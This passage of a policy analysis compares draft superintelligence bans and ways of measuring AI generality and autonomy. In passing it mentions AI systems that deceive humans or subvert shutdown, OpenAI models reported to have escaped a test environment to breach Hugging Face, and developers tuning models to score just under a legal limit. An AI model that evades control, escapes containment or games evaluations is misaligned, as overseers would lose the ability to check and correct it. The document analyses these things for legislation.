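| The same model as an agent | Disputed | Probably inside | Disputed | Disputed | "serious damage", "most domains", "long stretches" |
| Specialised hacking system | Disputed, perhaps inside | Disputed | Probably outside | Outside | "circumvent", "undermining", "all of" |

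The chess engine, the predictor and the taxi are easy to classify as narrow under every definition, which somewhat supports the claim that a ban would leave ordinary narrow tools alone. The taxi works autonomously in a fairly open-ended environment, but its only objective is to get the passenger to an address.

The chat model and the agent are hard to separate. The Hawley–Blumenthal requirement of long autonomous work should exclude a model that only answers questions. But if a programmer can turn that model into an agent with a free scaffold, someone could "easily" modify it to meet the requirement, which puts it in the same category as the agent. Section 3 of the British bill has no wording about easy modification, so the regulator would apparently judge each system as it stands. Whoever added the scaffold might then count as the developer of the illegal system.

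The compute rules apply in the same way to a model with or without its tools. A model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations would be above the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause but below the one for Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme.

The definitions differ most on the hacking system. Because it is narrow, it fails any comparison across most domains. But if it could disable military communications or lock the police out of their own databases, there would be a strong case for classing it as a superintelligence under section 3. ControlAI praises specialised AI in its British campaign statement, but its definition does not exempt it. Perhaps that is right, since a narrow weapon can be as dangerous as a general one. The British bill would therefore separate systems by how dangerous they are, rather than by whether they are narrow or general.

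### Which humans, and which tasks?

Most of the disputed entries in the American columns come from comparing AI with people. "Human cognitive performance" could refer to the average adult, a qualified professional or the best person in the world. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 80 of a regulator's 100 test tasks, a professional in the relevant field on 45, and the best person in the world on 15. It exceeds human performance on most tasks only if the standard is the average adult.

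She also needs a list of domains before she can say what counts as "most" of them. Say the model beats professionals in six domains out of ten, including mathematics, programming and translation, and loses in the other four, including medicine. It has won in most domains, so the ban covers it. If she then divides medicine into eight specialities and the model loses in each, it has won in only six out of seventeen, and the same model is legal. A statute that left this list to an agency would let the agency decide what the ban covers.

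The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, tried to avoid the first of these problems by choosing the highest human standard. Its ordinance covered technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). The council passed it 7–0, and in November 2026 the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto it. She objected that it left open how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them and what enforcement would involve. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that the city couldn't currently enforce it but hoped it would prompt other cities to act. Even with a clearer choice of human, somebody would still have had to decide how large a lead is "vast" and test systems that belong to private companies.

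A definition based on outcomes needs neither a reference human nor a list of tasks. It is also closer to what legislators care about, since nobody proposes prison for building a system that is only good at harmless tasks. But it is hard for a regulator to apply. To show directly that a system can render the police ineffective, she would have to let it try against the real police or build an imitation realistic enough for the result to be meaningful. Failure wouldn't prove the system harmless, because it may have lacked the right tools during the test.

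The most convincing evidence would come from a real attack, but by then the ban would have failed. Even a real attack might not be enough evidence if the target were a private company. The Hugging Face breach showed that OpenAI's models could get past one company's defences. A prosecutor would still have had to argue that this implied serious damage to national security and an ability to defeat or evade soldiers, spies, ministers or the police.

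Whether an AI system can cause a given outcome also depends on the target. A system that can break into the police radio network through a flaw in the network's software may be illegal until engineers fix the flaw. A new flaw could then make it illegal again, even though the AI system hasn't changed. A comparison with humans is at least steadier, because people's abilities change slowly.

### Regulating precursors

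Both bans address this difficulty by restricting *precursors*, things that would come before a superintelligence and that people can detect earlier. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the aim as monitoring and restricting such inputs before they can materially contribute to a superintelligence. The three kinds in the British draft are skills, research that would speed up work on superintelligence, and resources. Resources must include compute, but the draft gives no figure for it.

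In section 5, ControlAI lists four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons or dangerous robots. Ministers could add to the list with Parliament's approval. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise that skill "independently", which gives the draft a legal test of autonomy that Aguirre's scheme lacks.

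Under section 5(4), a system acts independently if the people involved play a "nominal or perfunctory" part, or only supply resources and access or carry out what the system directs. It also does so if their part is otherwise too small to amount to "meaningful human direction or control" over the important steps. The coding agent that works for an hour and then asks a person to click "approve" acts independently if she clicks without reading, because her part is then perfunctory, but probably doesn't if she studies the plan and sometimes rejects it. The test therefore depends on how people use the system as well as on what it can do, so the regulator would need to know what the person actually did.

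The test can also cover a chat model with no tools. Suppose a man with access to a laboratory asks the model how to make a dangerous virus and follows its instructions step by step. He fits the second part of the test because he supplies the equipment and carries out the model's instructions. His lawyer could reply that he did more than carry out instructions, because he chose the goal. The draft refers to control over the *steps* that lead to the outcome, which favours the prosecution, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

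The financial skill has a different weakness, since its definition sets no minimum sum. A narrow trading program that works unsupervised and earns enough to rent a server has obtained money "sufficient to acquire" services. Such earnings would be an odd sign of approaching superintelligence, and section 5(1) requires that greater proficiency in a skill be a reasonable indicator of that. But section 5(2) obliges ministers to list all four skills, including this one.

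These skills matter because section 7 of ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Facilitation includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, so someone could commit the offence without a superintelligence existing or being close. For most developers, the practical line would be material improvement, and section 3 would seldom matter.

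Under section 13(2), an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. Ministers may set test methods and thresholds, but under section 13(3) the results are evidence and "not conclusive". Suppose the regulations treat a rise of ten percentage points on a hacking test as a sign of material improvement, and a new model scores eight points higher than the last one. The improvement could still be material if an expert thought the gain came from solving the hardest problems.

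This makes it harder to cheat by training a model to score just under the limit, but also harder for an honest developer to know where the limit is. Two experts may disagree about the same eight points. ControlAI defines "material" only for the purposes of section 13, so the term has no formal definition in the criminal offence in section 7. A court would probably borrow the section 13 definition, but because the offence carries a prison sentence, the drafters would do better to apply the definition to both sections.

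Section 6 covers automated AI research, and section 14 makes intentionally pursuing it a separate offence. The forbidden objective is to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". The draft's examples range from choosing hypotheses to designing chips. Autonomy is material only if the system determines or materially influences the research's aims, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved those before each material stage.

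A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having a researcher approve each stage beforehand. Section 6 doesn't require the approval to be careful, so clicking "approve" without reading might be enough to keep the research legal. Under section 5(4), by contrast, a system still counts as independent if human involvement is perfunctory. The inconsistency looks like an oversight, and ControlAI could fix it by using the same standard of human control in both sections.

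Burnham has since described the same kind of research as a danger. He told a parliamentary committee that AI systems able to build themselves without human control would be a "tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants an international agreement on four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The guardrails set goals for safety, openness and independent checks, but none includes a ban on building a specific capability.

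The American bill also covers precursors. Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. An earlier press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban. Under the summary issued with it, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability, which would let the rest of the system remain.

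Some of these characteristics are broad if the bill doesn't qualify them. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, though it is as narrow as a chess engine. The term for helping with weapons, "uplift", doesn't require the system to work alone, so a protein-structure predictor that saved a weapons scientist a month might have that characteristic. It would probably not have the British skill, because the scientist would still be directing the work. Counting precursors could therefore raise doubts about whether the line covers two of the systems that every definition of superintelligence excludes.

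A regulator can test for precursors. She can set a system loose on a copy of a network and see whether it gets in, which is far easier than finding out whether it could defeat the British state. But companies also have good reasons to improve these skills. A security firm might build an AI that breaks into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can fix the holes. A better version of that product would also be better at unauthorised access if somebody misused it. ControlAI's draft requires ministers to show that the precautions they prescribe are no more restrictive than the threat requires, but that safeguard applies to regulations made under section 13, not to the offence in section 7. Section 7 also rules out the defence that the work was meant to produce benefits. The firm could still argue at a criminal trial that it designed its improvements for authorised access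 only.

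## Can generality be measured?

The American bills on superintelligence refer to "most domains" and "a broad range of domains or tasks". A court could apply those phrases only with a sound way to measure how general a system is. Researchers have proposed several measures, but they disagree partly because "general" can mean either *breadth*, which is how many kinds of task a system can already do, or *adaptability*, which is how well it learns new kinds of task.

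A system can perform many tasks but be poor at learning new ones, or the reverse. Suppose one company trains an office model separately on 500 tasks, from tax returns to travel bookings, and it fails at anything else. Another company sells a model that can do only ten tasks but can learn an eleventh from a short manual. If a regulator counts tasks, the office model looks fifty times as general. But the regulator can list everything the office model does before it goes on sale, whereas the learning model may later acquire abilities the regulator never tested. Aguirre's definition of strong generality covers both the range of tasks and the ability to learn new ones.

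### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a theoretical measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and concluded that most of them came down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their formula turns that into a number:

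Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, in which the agent acts and collects rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within a limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment.

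The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Some weighting is unavoidable because E contains infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. For example, if the shortest program for a maze were 10 bits long and the shortest for a card game were 20 bits (real programs would be longer), the maze would have a weight of 1 in 1,024 and the card game a weight of about one in a million. Mastering the maze would therefore add about a thousand times as much to the score.

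Nobody can calculate the result, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces the maze, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that this is the *halting problem*. Legg and Hutter accept that K can only be approximated. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they suggest replacing it with a measure by Leonid Levin that also takes account of how long the program runs.

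Even a good approximation would suit a regulator badly, because it would give almost no weight to environments that take an enormous program to describe. A hospital's computer network is one such environment, so an agent that could break into it would gain almost nothing in its score. The regulator could avoid this by adding up results over a smaller set of environments that she cares about, but whoever chose the set would be deciding what counts as general, as with a list of domains.

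### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. He argues against measuring skill itself, because a developer can give a system enough built-in knowledge or practice to make it highly skilled at any number of tasks while it can hardly generalise. The measure therefore has to account for what the system knew at the start (its *priors*), how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differed from the old ones.

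Suppose two programs with similar initial knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. A test of playing strength would score them equally, but on Chollet's measure the quicker learner is far more intelligent. The quicker learner also matters more to a regulator, because it may learn its next ability in just an afternoon with a user, without further work by the developer.

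Chollet thinks generality can be measured meaningfully only over a stated range of tasks, so he would compare AI with people and start both from similar basic knowledge. That is difficult with language models because they are trained on a large part of the internet, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a "new" puzzle resembles something in the training data. To put his approach into practice, Chollet created ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that rely on very little prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation now maintains its successors, including ARC-AGI-3.

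### Grading AI against people

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and breadth separately. It grades performance by comparing a system with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Breadth is either narrow or general. The paper rates AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging and general.

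A legislator could use such a grid directly, for example by requiring a licence for general systems at the expert level or above. The grid would also settle which humans to compare systems with. But Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tests. A general system's grade also depends on how it does at most tasks, so a model at the 99th percentile in hacking and the 30th in nearly everything else would count only as "emerging".

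*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and specifies the tests. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results tend to correlate in people. The paper leaves out physical abilities and senses such as touch, and gives ten points to each of the ten remaining domains.

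| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain breaks down into smaller tests. To test memory storage, an evaluator might ask the system about a film she showed it the previous weekend. To test reasoning, she might ask it to plan a trip around fixed dates, or to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards by telling it whether each attempt is right or wrong.

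These scores are old for this field. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the figures that Hendrycks and colleagues had published a year earlier. The 57% is GPT-5's score, and regulators shouldn't use it to estimate the score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

The score mostly measures breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues label only the card-sorting test "adaptation", and it is worth one point out of 100. Induction, worth four points, and memory storage, worth ten, also relate to learning. But a system that got no points on any of the three could still score 85%.

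The points also don't reflect how dangerous an ability is. A system earns one point for musical judgement and another for quickly drawing circles with a mouse. A model that handled only text could score at most 72%, because it would lose the points for the visual and auditory domains and most of those for working memory. If a law set its threshold at 75%, that model would stay below it even if it were the best in the world at hacking.

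Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human abilities. People who do well on a few mental tests will probably do well on others, so a short exam can stand in for a long one. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a person. Evaluators therefore have much less reason to assume that a model that passes their tests can also do related things they didn't test.

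Different graders may also reach different totals, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of setting a fixed exam. They expect people to grade systems themselves and judge whether other graders have been reasonable. Evaluators can always switch to new questions, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but a developer facing prosecution would want a more definite test.

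Hendrycks and colleagues worry that what they call "capability contortions" hide models' weaknesses. A model with no long-term memory can reread a huge transcript before every reply, and one that makes up facts can search the web. They are right that these workarounds could fail on a job lasting weeks. For legal purposes, though, a workaround that succeeds is a capability, because a network attack does the same harm whether the attacker remembered the password or looked it up.

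The scale's maximum is also too low for some of the laws under discussion. A score of 100% means that a system matches a highly proficient adult, so it can't show how far the system exceeds human ability. The score therefore can't be used to test for superintelligence, although a regulator could use it to confirm that a system had no obvious gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another limitation, which also applies to Chollet's measure. Neither definition makes clear whether a system only has to do tasks on request or must also set its own goals.

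### How the average decides the result

A regulator who wants one number has to combine the ten scores. Suppose system A scores 60 out of 100 in every domain, while system B scores 100 in six domains and 0 in the other four. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 60 for both. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 60 for A but 0 for B, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the legal threshold is 50, both systems exceed it under the arithmetic mean, but only A does under the geometric mean.

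The geometric mean is closer to what most people understand by "general", because B is useless at four kinds of task out of ten. But B may well be the more dangerous system if its six strengths include programming and reasoning. A company could also easily evade a legal threshold based on the geometric mean by stopping its model from processing sound, since a zero in that domain would make the total zero.

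GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 0 because it scores 0 for memory storage. If it scored 1 out of 100 in that domain, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 57.1, but its geometric mean would jump to about 39. Legislators would probably not want such a small improvement in one ability to change a model's score that much. Hendrycks and colleagues simply add the domain scores, but they concede that other weights would be reasonable and that a single total could mislead. A system could reach 90% with no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

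Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of average on real models in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They started with 14 abilities and kept the four they considered most relevant to whether a model is general-purpose: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model labelled each of more than 16,000 test questions by how much of each ability it demands. A system's score for an ability is the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time.

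The choice of average made little difference. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33 on the arithmetic mean, 5.26 on the geometric mean and 5.19 on the harmonic mean, which penalises weak areas most. This is somewhat reassuring, but the four abilities leave out memory and hearing, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 had some of their largest gaps on the ten-domain test. The models may therefore look balanced partly because of which abilities Burden and colleagues kept.

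The choice of threshold mattered much more. Of the 15 models in the study, eight have an arithmetic mean above 3.5, four are above 4.0, and only o1 is above 4.5. Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 captures models people would intuitively call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's mean is 3.90, so a strict threshold of 4.0 would exclude it. It would also exclude Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which scored 3.73, while including a DeepSeek model with 14 billion, which scored 4.13.

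They also considered counting how many abilities reach a minimum level instead of averaging scores. This too is sensitive to the threshold the regulator chooses, since requiring one more ability changes the status of several models. But it is easier to explain, because legislators can debate how many abilities to require without knowing what a geometric mean is. For example, if the law covers any system that scores at least 50 in seven of ten domains, A is covered and B isn't. If it requires only five, both are covered.

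### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to test adaptability. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal might be, and reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of the series as creating puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a system a higher score for completing a level in fewer actions. ARC Prize compares the system's action count with a human baseline, scores each level from 0% to 115%, and averages the results into a total that can't exceed 100%. The count includes exploratory actions, so it reflects how much experience the player needed. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it.

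When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so they still fit in its context window.

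| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Suppose a law drew the line at 50% on the Standard harness. Astra would be over the line at high effort and under it at medium effort, although the user changes only the effort setting. On the Provider Adapter, it would be far over the line even with no reasoning effort. The law would have to specify the scaffold and the effort setting as well as the score before a regulator could say which side Astra was on.

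OpenAI had argued since July that the Standard harness understates its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again from scratch each turn. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games, so a typical person scores well below 100%.

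This is a fair point about what Sol could do in ordinary use, since ChatGPT already has both features. ARC Prize also has fair reasons for keeping the Standard harness. Scores are comparable only if every model works under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

Mixing the two produces bad comparisons. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits it had made the same mistake and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. A regulator deciding which company has the better model should use those figures, but the Provider Adapter result is more relevant to what someone could do with Astra. Even a developer's own scaffold might not show the most a model can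 do. Nvidia built a scaffold that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

OpenAI and ARC Prize draw different conclusions from Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling, and TNW reports that the company used the 99.9% score to declare the AGI era. ARC Prize calls the result a step change, and its Greg Kamradt says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark". Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and that it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

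ARC Prize's interpretation is better supported. A model that can learn unfamiliar games faster than most people is adaptable in a sense relevant to Chollet's theory. But the action count covers only what happens during the game and leaves out everything the model learned in training, which would count as priors or experience under Chollet's definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader worry that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence.

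Earlier versions of ARC also had problems. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 88% on the original puzzles with an almost unlimited computing budget, but only 53% after adjusting for the budget, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). By then, competitors had run about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and the puzzles' designers suspected that entries had become fitted to the test. ARC Prize rightly responded to AI progress by making harder versions, but a law can't be rewritten as easily as a test.

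If Congress had set the line at 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, that score would have seemed very remote, yet Astra would have reached it within six months. After that, the benchmark would have done little to distinguish Astra from a more capable system, since both would score near 100% with a good scaffold. The line would also have excluded Sol, which scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, although OpenAI credits it with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics. A statute could name a body to choose and replace the tests, but that body would then decide where the line falls.

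### "Significant generality" in European law

The EU already has a legal definition that depends on generality. Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify how much generality is significant, how wide the range must be, or what counts as competent. One of its recitals says only that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the training data.

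The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replace this phrase with something companies can check. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities a model must have. Under its "indicative criterion", a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video.

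The compute figure is a stand-in for the billion parameters in the recital. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A billion-parameter model would therefore reach 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission prefers compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation, having decided that its examples of smaller models came from academics and non-profits and weren't representative of what the Act should cover.

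The type of output matters because a narrow model can take as much compute to train as a broad one. The Commission gives the example of a chess model that took 10²⁴ operations to train. It is over the compute threshold but produces no language, images or video, so the criterion doesn't cover it. The same is true of a weather model trained with that much compute. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. According to the Commission, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities.

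Language is only a rough guide, though. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets both parts of the criterion because it generates text, but it can only transcribe, and the Commission says it is not general-purpose. Conversely, a model that fails the criterion still counts as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality. AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as general-purpose, would need that exception, as would a system that could learn any video game as quickly as a person.

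The exceptions are sensible, but they rely on the undefined phrase again. Suppose a model took 10²⁴ operations to train and writes software in many programming languages but is poor at everything else. Its developer could say that programming is a single task. The Commission could reply that building a website, finding a security flaw and designing a database are distinct tasks. The 10²³ figure wouldn't settle this dispute about what counts as a task.

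The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it may use benchmarks in future. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Using compute seems an acceptable compromise for now, because the basic duties are fairly light. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists them: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to the separate class of models with systemic risk.

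### What a regulator could measure today

A regulator could keep the Commission's criterion as a first filter, then test the models that meet it on a published list of domains and report a score for each domain. With each score, she would need to state which people she compared the model with, which scaffold it used and how much reasoning effort it was allowed. To decide which models need a licence, she could count the domains in which a model reaches a set level, because an average would give one extreme score too much influence.

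Adaptability needs a separate test with tasks that developers haven't seen. She could give people and models the same unfamiliar problems, as ARC Prize does, and count how many attempts each needs. The problems would have to go well beyond games, and she would have to replace them regularly. Burden and colleagues' method would help because its scale is tied to how demanding a question is rather than to a particular set of questions. They also found that a model's scores could predict fairly well which new questions it would answer correctly, so she could use a limited test to learn something about tasks she hadn't tried.

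A breadth score would be good enough to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and probably good enough for licensing if developers could appeal. It would not show whether a model was dangerous, because a narrow hacking system would still score low. It also would not measure how long a system can work without help, which is a matter of autonomy.

It would also be least reliable for superintelligence. Burden and colleagues propose a scale based on how many people can solve a problem: one in ten at level 1, and one in a thousand at level 3. A regulator can check the lower levels directly with a few dozen volunteers per question, but at level 5 would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. Burden and colleagues suggest recruiting experts or extrapolating from easier questions instead, which may be adequate for research. But a prosecutor trying to prove that a system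 exceeds human performance in most domains would be relying on levels that nobody can check by testing ordinary people.

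## Can autonomy be measured?

"Autonomy" can refer to at least three properties of an AI system: how much freedom it has (for example, whether it must ask before it acts), how long and difficult a job it can finish alone, and how able it is to keep going when people want it to stop. A law that restricted autonomous AI would have to specify which.

A system can have any of these without the others. A program that checks every minute whether a website is up, and restarts it if it isn't, acts without asking anyone, but the job is trivial and its owner can switch it off. A coding agent may be able to do a day's work alone but still stop for approval before every command because its user never changed the default setting. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face were formally allowed very little freedom, but they got out of their test environment.

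The draft laws mix these meanings. ControlAI's test of whether a system acts "independently" depends on what the people around it do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has one criterion for whether a system can work for long stretches and another for whether it could get around human control.

### What is left for the user to do

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They treat it as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical agent that has the same model and tools at each level and whose user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

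| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
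| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again.

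This could work well for deciding how a bank or hospital may use an agent, but it would make a poor capability line. A developer could move an agent from level 5 to level 4 by adding an approval box, without making it less capable. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that can do so without the click. They leave open how to stop users from approving everything without reading it.

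One proposed way to find an agent's level is an *assisted evaluation*. The tester sets a pass mark, say 80% of the tasks, and first runs the agent without help. An agent that passes is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches the pass mark. But a capable agent will fail the unassisted round if its designer made it wait for permission, and a weak agent will fail because it can't do the work. Both might end up at level 4, though only the capable one becomes much more dangerous when somebody removes the permission step. A tester might be able to distinguish them from the user's log of what happened, but not from the level alone.

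The numbering isn't standard either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, compares several schemes in which "level 3" means different things. In Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* it is an equal collaboration between person and AI, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scheme the agent already leads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's scheme to help companies sort the agents they build for themselves. A statute would still need to include the full definition.

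### Autonomy and what a system can affect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think that besides an agent's autonomy, a regulator needs to know its *efficacy* (how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality. They score four systems from 0 to 5 on each property.

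| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, no tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as Claude with tools because both carry out long sequences of actions without a person directing each one. But AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. A legal line at autonomy level 4 would put the taxi over it and the general-purpose agent under it, the opposite of what supporters of a capability line want. They would need to use at least two of the four scores, and probably three.

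Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain each score but don't supply a test others could use to reproduce it. They also stress that the profile changes when the same model gets new tools or memory, so a regulator would have to rate the agent again each time.

### Why the levels work for cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from a scale for driving automation. The Society of Automotive Engineers, an American standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions.

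*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reduces the levels of driving automation to three facts: where the car may operate, who is responsible for the driving, and who takes over when something goes wrong. All three can be stated definitely because the job is always the same. A company can declare that its taxi needs no driver on dry city streets below 40 miles an hour, and a regulator can check that claim by watching the taxi on those streets.

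In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version of the scale, a level 4 agent can independently perform "all tasks" in certain circumstances. For a taxi, these are tasks such as steering, braking and signalling, but there is no equivalent list for a coding agent. It might restart a server without help, need occasional advice to design a database, and be very bad at negotiating with a supplier. A regulator could still use the scale by certifying the agent for a particular job, such as routine bookkeeping at level 4. That may well be sensible, but it is regulation by use, which supporters of a capability line consider insufficient for general systems.

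### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by inspecting an agent's scaffold without running it. They rated applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents, as lower, middle or higher on each of five attributes. They assessed impact by which actions the agent can take and whether the software confines it to a protected part of the computer. They assessed oversight by whether the agent's interactions follow a fixed sequence, whether it consults a person, and whether a person can see what it is doing.

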